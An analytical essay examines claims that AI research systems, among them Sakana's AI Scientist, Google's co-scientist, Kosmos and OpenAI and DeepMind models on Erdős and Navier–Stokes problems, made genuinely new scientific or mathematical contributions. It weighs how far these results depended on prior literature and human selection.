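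This is a good defence of the claim that the system wrote the paper, since choosing a draft is not the same as writing one. It is a less convincing defence of the system's judgement, because people who knew machine learning chose one idea from 25 and one manuscript from 24, just as Lenat had to pick out the best of AM's concepts. Papers drawn at random would have been better evidence of what the system can do without human selection. The developers considered sending everything to the reviewers but did not want to, which is understandable given that there were 37 write-ups in all.

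A larger study gives some idea of what such systems propose before anyone selects among their ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas, each from a set of five papers, using five methods, one of them modelled on the AI Scientist. They converted the texts into numerical representations of meaning and measured how far each idea lay from the centre of its starting set. The average distance was 0.320 for the AI Scientist method and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a human paper may cite one of the five only in passing and be about something else. Distance between texts is also a crude measure of originality, since a small change to a known method can be an important idea. Still, the result is consistent with the work of Beel and colleagues,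 who mostly saw familiar techniques applied to the template they had supplied.

The developers claim less about the system's ideas than the publicity might suggest. Sakana AI says version 1 "autonomously generated novel ideas", but Lu and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. They also say it is unclear whether AI can produce ideas resembling the great conceptual leaps in science. They expect better models to fix many of the current faults. Models have improved a lot since the workshop, but the workshop result cannot show whether newer models produce better ideas.

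### Agents4Science

The workshop hid the AI's role from reviewers, but Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford University researchers organised in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI as its first author. The organisers expected AI to lead the work, including the hypotheses. AI systems also did much of the reviewing. The Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* collects comments from Australian researchers, two of whom attended the conference.

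According to David Powers of Flinders University, one of the two attendees, the conference received 315 submissions. Technical checks reduced these to 254, AI reviewers cut them to 80, and human reviewers chose the final 48. (Before the event Powers had mentioned 24 acceptances, but he also gave an acceptance rate of about 16 per cent, which fits 48.) The AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their standards differed widely, and Gemini gave the great majority of papers full marks. The other attendee, Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney, said that the AI reviewers often missed a paper's core idea and focused on surface features. If so, their approval is even weaker evidence of a conceptual contribution than the workshop's approval.

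Unlike the workshop, the conference required authors to state how much of the work AI had done in each of four phases. In fewer than a third of submissions, authors credited AI with more than 95 per cent of the hypothesis development, compared with almost half for data analysis and over half for writing. These are the authors' own estimates, and AI may have done most of the work on the hypothesis in many of the other papers. But the pattern is consistent with Chitizadeh's impression that the early conceptual stages relied heavily on people and that the AI systems often struggled with novelty.

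Powers was more enthusiastic, especially about a prize-winning paper on markets in which freelancers bid for work. Two AI systems had been closely involved at every stage. The team of computer scientists found it hard to keep the systems on track but said the systems had contributed expertise in economics that the team lacked. Supplying missing expertise is a real contribution to a project, but ideas that are new to computer scientists may be familiar to any economist.

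## Google's AI co-scientist and hypotheses that matched unpublished results

Unlike the workshop reviewers who scored the AI Scientist's papers, in 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, could compare an AI system's output with a known answer. His group and that of his colleague Tiago Costa had worked out how an unusual kind of mobile DNA spreads between bacterial species, but had not yet published the result. They put the question to the AI co-scientist, a system Google was building to propose hypotheses. About two days later it returned five, and the top-ranked one resembled their own. According to the news report behind Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025), nobody in the team had shared the findings.

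Google's full account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. On the same day Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would open the system to individual researchers under the name Hypothesis Generation.

### How the co-scientist works

A scientist starts the co-scientist by typing in a research goal. Several agents built on Google's Gemini language model then divide the work. A generation agent searches the literature and simulates debates between scientists to produce the first hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews each one, partly by searching the web. An evolution agent revises hypotheses by simplifying them, extending them or adding ideas from others, and a proximity agent tracks which ones are similar.

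A ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates about their merits, and adjusts their ratings in a way similar to the Elo system in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a chess player with a 200-point lead should win about three times in four. The system summarises what the winning hypotheses had in common and where the losing ones fell short, gives this summary to the other agents, and repeats the process. But a language model also judges the debates, so a high rating shows only that a hypothesis tends to win them.

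Some of the proposals have held up in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and the co-scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the co-scientist's blocked the scarring. The test was prospective and included an expert for comparison, which is rare, but it was tiny. If all five drugs had been equally promising and two worked, there would have been a 30 per cent chance that both were the co-scientist's. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends reading similar results on leukaemia drugs narrowly, as showing that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates that received support in laboratory tests. Choosing a promising drug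 is useful, but it is a smaller conceptual step than explaining something that had puzzled a field.

### Heads without tails

The phage case was an attempt at such an explanation. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail can attach only to certain bacteria, so it largely determines which species the phage can enter.

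Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are dormant stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome. When a suitable phage becomes active in the cell, the PICI also becomes active, copies itself and travels to new cells in particles made from the phage's parts. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs or cf-PICIs, makes its own small heads but uses tails from phages. Those tails should limit cf-PICIs to the few hosts that the tails can enter, yet cf-PICIs are found in very different species, which raises the question of how they spread so widely.

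Penadés and Costa describe the discovery in an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*. They had a strain of *Klebsiella* in which the island copied itself and packed its DNA into heads, yet never reached another cell. Like other phage biologists, they assumed that whatever leaves a burst cell is a complete particle, so they blamed the receiving bacteria and tried one recipient after another. The breakthrough came from a strain of *E. coli* with several dormant phages, which a student was deleting one at a time. Deleting one of them stopped the transfer, but the island was still activated, so evidently one phage was activating it and another was supplying the tails. The group realised that the heads leave the cell without tails and join compatible ones that phages have left outside, and that a head can enter a different species by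 joining a different tail.

Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the group's many years is misleading, because the group spent those years on experiments that ended in a tested mechanism, while the co-scientist produced an untested proposal. Some of the delay also had nothing to do with the puzzle. Penadés was almost ready to publish on these elements in 2010, but Richard Novick, who had discovered the first PICI, warned that readers would dismiss them as defective phages. Penadés says everything went very quickly after the *E. coli* result. Google DeepMind says the hypothesis would have saved the team years, but Costa estimated six months to a year in the interview.

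### What was left to infer

The group gave the system its question and a little background, but none of the unpublished data. According to a *New Scientist* article that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted, the system also had the group's 2023 paper on cf-PICIs. That paper's title already said that the family "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the researchers thought the islands could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell.

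Other parts of the hypothesis had also been published. A 2019 paper from Penadés's group, *Hijacking the Hijackers*, noted that PICIs in general travel in particles made of phage proteins and move between genera as well as within them. A 2022 review, *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, described PICIs as known to use multiple phages as helpers. Penadés adds that for fifty or sixty years biologists had been mixing heads from one mutant phage with tails from another and getting infectious particles.

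| Part of the explanation | In print before the test? | In the co-scientist's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make heads and need phage tails | Yes, in the 2023 paper | Yes |
| The tail determines which species a particle can enter | Yes, for many years | Yes |
| cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, and so reach different species | Only the use of several helpers, for PICIs in general | Yes, ranked first |
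| Heads leave the cell bare and pick up tails outside | No, though biologists had joined loose heads and tails in the laboratory | No |

The system had to infer the third row, a short step from the first two. It did not reach the fourth, which had held the group up. When the researchers asked how such particles could form, Penadés called its answer "crap". He also says that many of the new concepts in the group's experimental paper are missing from the co-scientist's output. The *Nature* paper's statement that the hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery" is fair for the conclusion but overstates the match on the mechanism. In the co-scientist's favour, it recommended studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that join head to tail. The group already knew from its own genetic experiments that these proteins determine which tails fit.

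### The objection and the replies

Critics object that the system already had access to most of the answer. Penadés largely agrees. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told *New Scientist*, and he describes the achievement as connecting existing findings rather than thinking of something completely novel. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also credits the system with synthesizing complex information, but calls the hypotheses "on-par with experts".

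Connecting published findings can still be a conceptual contribution, as Don Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was. King explains that such links stay hidden because no one can read and integrate all the relevant papers. That explanation doesn't quite fit this case, because Penadés's group knew the relevant facts and had published some of them. But the researchers weren't willing to doubt that particles leave the cell complete. The co-scientist may have succeeded because its reasoning left out the difficulty that was stopping them.

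The system is unlikely to have seen the finished answer. The group had kept the work secret because it was planning a patent on using these particles to target bacteria. When Penadés saw the output, he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no. But the question itself could still have contained a hint, because people who already know a solution tend to mention the facts that matter and leave out the ones that misled them. Penadés and Costa, for example, left out the failed *Klebsiella* transfers, which had made the right answer look wrong to them.

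The group also gave the same input to other AI systems, and none found the answer. Penadés says some failed even when given the paper that described it. One suggested that cf-PICIs use a single kind of tail that works on many species, which is sensible but would apply equally to other PICIs. So the step was not automatic for the language models of early 2025, but a model that misses an answer in a paper it has been given is a weak baseline. A better comparison would have been a phage biologist from another laboratory, given the 2023 paper and a few hours to work on the problem.

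Penadés attributes the success to the system's lack of bias. It does seem to have avoided the group's bias, but in a second test, also on a question with an unpublished answer, it seems to have adopted the literature's. The group asked why plasmids, small pieces of DNA that live in bacteria apart from the chromosome, generally lack the short packaging sequence that would let them travel in phage particles. The group's answer is that a plasmid that moved too freely would harm its own prospects. The co-scientist's hypotheses instead followed the view in most of the literature that mobile DNA is selfish, and Penadés called them "pretty cool, but they were wrong".

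That makes one success in two attempts, and the failure is much less well known. Penadés mentioned it near the end of the interview, whereas the success has appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and the news. He also acknowledged that the first question suited the system, calling it "the perfect system to test" because all the pieces were available.

One of the other four hypotheses may have a better claim to being new. It was that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Penadés had never considered this, and neither had Costa, who specialises in conjugation, or Eduardo Rocha, an expert on both subjects whom they emailed. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, report that some of the hypotheses opened new lines of research in the laboratories. At the time of the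 interview, the group had only begun to test the conjugation hypothesis. The three experts' surprise also doesn't establish that the idea was new, which would require a search of earlier work.

### Kosmos and its seven discoveries

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, starts from data as well as papers. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system runs data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel for up to 12 hours. It keeps their findings in a shared store and uses them to choose the next tasks. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final reports cites either the code or a publication, which makes its source unusually easy to check.

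Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, present seven discoveries, of which they call three reproductions and four novel. Their more detailed breakdown is more modest:

| What the run did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced a finding that was unpublished, or published after the language models' training cutoff | 2 |
| Reproduced a published finding that Kosmos did not open during the run | 1 |
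| Added new support for an existing discovery | 2 |
| Developed a new method of analysis | 1 |
| Made a discovery that people had not previously identified | 1 |

Two of the four "novel" results are therefore new evidence for ideas that people already had. One of these concerns a protein, SOD2, that may reduce scarring of the heart. The new method might count as conceptual, depending on what it consists of. The clearest candidate for a conceptual contribution is the last result, a proposed mechanism of ageing in neurons. One of the reproduced findings was already public, so the model may have been trained on it.

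The team behind the paper, which includes Edison Scientific staff and academic scientists who worked with the company on the discoveries, decided which results were new. Academic groups also rated the novelty of the findings, from moderate to complete. These people know their fields well, but the judgments would be more convincing if scientists with no stake in the paper had made them.

Mitchener and colleagues checked accuracy more strictly, asking scientists to assess 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 79.4 per cent overall: 85.5 per cent of statements based on data analysis, 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature, and 57.9 per cent (11 of 19) of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last sample is small, but Kosmos was least reliable in the part of its work closest to forming an explanation.

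One reproduction shows how much a dataset can narrow the search. Researchers had activated certain neurons in mice, which put the animals into a cool, torpor-like state that protected their brains from injury. Before this work was public, they gave Kosmos their measurements of chemicals in the brains and asked which metabolic changes might explain the protection. Kosmos concluded, as the researchers had, that the cooled brains were saving energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, a process called nucleotide salvage.

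Kosmos's estimates of the changes in the 15 most prominent chemicals agreed almost perfectly with the original estimates (R² = 0.998). This is weak evidence of insight, because both analyses used the same measurements. The shared interpretation is more impressive, but people had already chosen the experiment, the chemicals and the comparison between warm and cool mice. Kosmos also tried to rule out the rival explanation that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch, but as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, chemical levels measured at a single point in time can't settle that.

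### What a match can show

A system that matches an unpublished result has rediscovered it, so the match can be evidence that the system is able to infer but does not earn it credit for finding the result first. The evidence is stronger when more steps separate the input from the answer, and there were few in both the phage and mouse cases. A match can also suggest that the answer is correct, if the researchers who already had it tested it properly.

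But a match doesn't show that a system can recognise a good question. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says the team had been thinking about this question for over ten years.

### A better test

A stronger test would use many sealed questions. A system that can answer only three in ten questions of a certain kind has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding if its makers try just one, but less than a 5 per cent chance of getting six or more right out of ten. Mathematicians already ran a test like this in February 2026, when the First Proof challenge set ten research problems that the organisers had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Biology laboratories could deposit unpublished answers with a third party before any system sees the questions. The set should include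 problems like the plasmid one, where most of the literature suggests the wrong answer.

Someone who doesn't know the answer should write each prompt from published material. The organisers should date and store the full prompt, the papers supplied, the model version and every follow-up message. A critic could then check whether the wording revealed any of the answer, instead of relying on the researchers' memory of what they typed.

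The organisers also need to fix the number of hypotheses and publish all of them in ranked order. If a question has ten plausible answers, five random guesses will include the right one half the time, while the first guess alone will be right only one time in ten. Judges should break each sealed answer into parts beforehand and score the hypotheses without knowing who wrote them. In the phage case, a hypothesis would earn credit for proposing that the tails come from different phages, and more for proposing that bare heads leave the cell. This would keep people who already know the answer from mistaking a vague hypothesis for a full match.

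Finally, experts from other laboratories should receive the same papers and the same number of guesses as the co-scientist. For a test like the mouse study, they should also get the same dataset and objective. If most of them propose tails from different phages within a day, the co-scientist has matched a competent colleague who is new to the problem. If hardly any do, it has inferred something that people in the field find hard to see even with the evidence. The experts who hold the sealed answers can't provide this baseline, because knowing the result affects how they read the papers.

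## Erdős problems and solutions already in the literature

Beginning in October 2025, a series of claims about AI's work in mathematics went wrong because the answers were already in print and the people making the claims did not know it. In the phage test, by contrast, the researchers had not yet published their answer. The mathematical claims concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 after posing thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. By the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

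### "Listed as open" and "previously unsolved"

Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches. When he entered one of the open problems, it returned a paper that had solved it. Scientific American reports that he then contacted Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, and that they found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems* dates Sellke's post about the results to 17 October.

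Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, but Weil had taken "open" to mean that no mathematician had solved the problems.

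The searches were still useful. Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on already solved problems. Their published list has ten such problems, plus ten (not eleven) with notable partial progress in the literature. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom had hoped from the start to clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

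Old solutions can be hard to find because a paper may answer one of Erdős's questions without mentioning him and may use the vocabulary of another subject. But Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching for existing solutions.

The confusion recurred within months. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college, were giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a language model had fully resolved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős contained the answer. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the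 site to search the literature more carefully.

By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody found an earlier one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) accepts that the problem was open but calls it minor and says that it was solved with known methods. People also contributed more than the choice of problem. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress when it was told that nobody knew the answer, so he and Price wrote prompts that made problems seem easier than they were. Such a prompt contains no mathematical hint, but an account of how the proof was found should include it.

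### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

Announcements like these rarely mention failed attempts, but Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report theirs in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's site to Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that soon afterwards took part in the First Proof challenge. An AI checker picked out the promising answers, and mathematicians then judged whether these were correct and new.

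| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker flagged as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could grade | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers already in earlier work | 9 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the gradable answers were wrong, even though the AI checker had already passed them. Another 50 were correct but did not answer the question Erdős had in mind. He sometimes worded problems loosely, which can allow an easy answer that does not resolve the intended question. The proof of the easy version is still valid, so checking its logic would not expose the mistake.

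In five of the nine cases with earlier solutions, Aletheia found the solution in the literature. In the other four, it worked out an answer, and people later found essentially the same result in earlier sources. Problem 397, for example, had appeared on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, and someone in an online discussion of the test had called it "too easy". The main result for Problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post. A remark in a 1981 paper had settled Problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question.

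Feng and colleagues call these four cases "independent rediscovery" because Aletheia's logs contain no record of it opening the earlier source. But they acknowledge that the logs would not reveal contamination from the training data, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI. They consider Problem 1089 a very likely case. Although Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, it repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel in its reasoning, and the sequel has nearly the same title and authors. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes any claim of originality unsafe.

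The four apparently new answers are modest. The answer to Problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, which Aletheia misquoted and attributed to a paper that Feng and colleagues could not find. For Problem 1040, Aletheia settled one of two questions with a simple example and got the other wrong.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 654 is an example of a small but real idea. The problem asks whether, in any set of n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on a vertical axis, at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ, and half on a horizontal axis, at positions 2ʲ and −2ʲ, where k and j run over the same range of whole numbers from 10 upwards. A circle meets a line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would pass through two on each axis. A standard theorem about chords would then make a power of 3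 equal to a power of 2, which is impossible here. But 2ʲ and −2ʲ are equally far from every point on the vertical axis, and the same is true with the axes swapped. Each point therefore has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others, so the answer is no.

The argument is neat, but Erdős himself called the problem "perhaps too optimistic". Earlier papers also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as only partly solved.

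The strongest of the four is probably Problem 1051, about when the sum of a certain infinite series is irrational. Aletheia answered it in full, and mathematicians later generalised the result considerably in a paper to which Aletheia also contributed. Feng and colleagues conclude from the whole study that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

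### A public record that people can revise

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions that AI systems produced alone, solutions they produced with people, searches that turned up earlier solutions, and proofs that AI translated into a formal language. It also distinguishes AI solutions with no known precedent from those for which someone later found comparable work, so an entry can move when someone finds an older paper. A problem may appear several times, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts problems and entries separately.

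Problem 397 shows why such a record needs revising. Besides Aletheia, GPT-5.2 Pro combined with Aristotle also solved it in January 2026. Aristotle is a tool from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Lean checks that each step follows from the previous ones, but not whether someone has already proved the theorem. When someone noticed the Chinese test, the judgment of the proof's novelty changed, though the proof was still correct.

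Problem 935 changed category even faster. Feng and colleagues posted their study on 29 January and counted Aletheia's partial answer as new. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, then noticed that he had used the same construction in a comment on another problem the previous November. By 5 February Feng and colleagues had reclassified the answer as a rediscovery. The evidence of independence is better than for Problem 1089, because Aletheia's logs contain no visit to that page and the comment appeared after the model's training cutoff. The argument was at the level of a graduate exercise, so two solvers could easily arrive at it separately.

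The correction reduced the number of new answers from five to four. The abstract of the revised study still gives five, and *From Solvers to Research* repeats that figure, while Quanta Magazine and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* give four. Citations of such figures should include the date.

Studies that start from a fixed set of problems can show how often AI fails, which a list of contributions cannot, because people seldom report failed attempts. According to Quanta Magazine, another Google DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5 per cent, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

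### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof and added individual comments. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so obscurity cannot explain the model's result.

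The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is well chosen. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if their horizontal and vertical distances are 1 and 8, or 4 and 7, in either order, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Each point well inside the grid therefore has 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1.

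Using numbers with more and more such representations, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen in any arrangement. The OpenAI model found arrangements, for ever larger n, with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. In a worked example by Alon and colleagues, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best known upper limit on the exponent is 4/3.

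The model started from the connection between the grid and number theory. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, called number fields, whose counterparts of the whole numbers form grids in higher-dimensional spaces. The construction takes the points of such a grid in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane. Some elements of the field have size 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to a point moves the point's projection by exactly one unit, so a field with many such elements produces many unit distances.

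This works because the numbers of points and pairs both multiply as the dimension grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each added dimension multiplies the points by 100 and the unit-distance pairs by 110. Then f dimensions give 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ pairs, so the exponent is log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, for every f. The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree (roughly, dimension) in which the pairs keep growing faster than the points.

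### What was new in the proof

Much of what the proof uses was already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number fields whose grids do not become too sparse as the degree rises. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built such towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Other researchers had used similar towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The model obtained many elements of size 1 with a counting argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who had needed only one element, for a different purpose.

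Alon and colleagues identify the key novelty as two lemmas, or intermediate results. One turns a high-dimensional grid with many elements of size 1 into a set of points in the plane, and the other shows that suitable fields contain enough of those elements. They also highlight the decision to let the degree of the field go to infinity. Erdős had used more and more primes in a single field, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the field. Arul Shankar notes that some number theorists routinely vary the field, but that letting its degree grow is much less common.

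Sawin explains why this step was easy to miss. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another fixed field and take larger and larger sets of points from it, but every such field gives essentially Erdős's original bound, so the calculation gives no reason to think that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase but found this "very scary", because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

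The evidence that the idea came from the model is also better than in most earlier cases. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Tim Gowers says the solution involved no human intervention after the model had been trained and given the problem. The mathematicians could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working. Shankar found that it spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture and went quickly through a wide range of ideas before reaching the crucial one, which it then pursued methodically. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

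Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related works. Readers would assume that a person who left them out had not known them, but a language model is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. The chain of thought does not settle whether the model drew on these works, though Victor Wang thinks it probably indicates that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Nobody had successfully applied these methods to unit distances before, so the disproof is not a rediscovery. The model deserves credit for the new combination and the two lemmas, but much of what it combined is due to earlier authors.

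### Judging the size of the idea

Checking that a proof is correct doesn't measure how much new thinking it took. Gowers suggests measuring this by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the unit distance problem, his hints begin with looking for a counterexample and generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin added the hint to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers suspects that the complete list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Guth and Katz's work on the related problem of distinct distances, which brought surprising new tools into the subject. He acknowledges that this is speculation. A short hint can still be very hard to think of, and Gowers himself had never considered trying to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

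Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long searching as they did studying the AI's proof. Without that proof, though, they would have had no particular reason to look. Bloom likewise thinks that, to succeed, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős's belief, persist with other number fields and know the right theory. On this view, the model contributed partly by choosing which direction to pursue, which is a conceptual matter even when the techniques are old. Wood also cautions against generalising from this success, because it does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

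Bloom asks whether a proof teaches mathematicians something new about the problem, and for this disproof his answer is "a moderated yes". The disproof shows that number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected, but it does not introduce the powerful geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a disproof, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

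Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three colleagues soon used techniques related to this approach to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, another long-standing problem associated with Erdős. Roughly, the conjecture is that either adding the members of a set to one another or multiplying them together must produce many different results. They found sets of real numbers with both fewer sums and fewer products than expected. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

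## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over independence

For the unit distance problem, mathematicians could read the model's chain of thought and ask which published papers it had drawn on. A later OpenAI proof started a dispute about unpublished work. On 8 September 2026, the company announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released closely related results. They had used OpenAI's Codex throughout their work, and Buckmaster wanted to know whether the company's model had learned from their drafts.

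### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* therefore sees no immediate practical consequences in a blowup, though it is surprising that such simple laws allow one.

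OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and blows up under a smooth force, while its energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. Allowing a force makes the problem easier in one respect, because a mathematician can choose any flow and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. But if the flow blows up, the force usually does too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the growing terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

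The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that a smooth force can make a fluid's flow break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

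OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and redirected the work. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of every open Millennium problem, along with some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the unforced Euler equations and proved that solutions can blow up. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the researchers steered the work without supplying the mathematics.

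### An approach with a published history

The Lean check doesn't show where the approach came from. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer models to find a blowup of the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Similar methods came to dominate the field. Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a badly behaved force.

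Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains their method with an abstract equation, N(u) = f, where N stands for the terms that govern the flow u. Suppose a flow u_lo, which varies gradually in space, already solves the equation with a smooth force. The method adds a finely rippled correction, u_hi, shortly before the blowup time. This requires an extra force

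f_hi = N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo).

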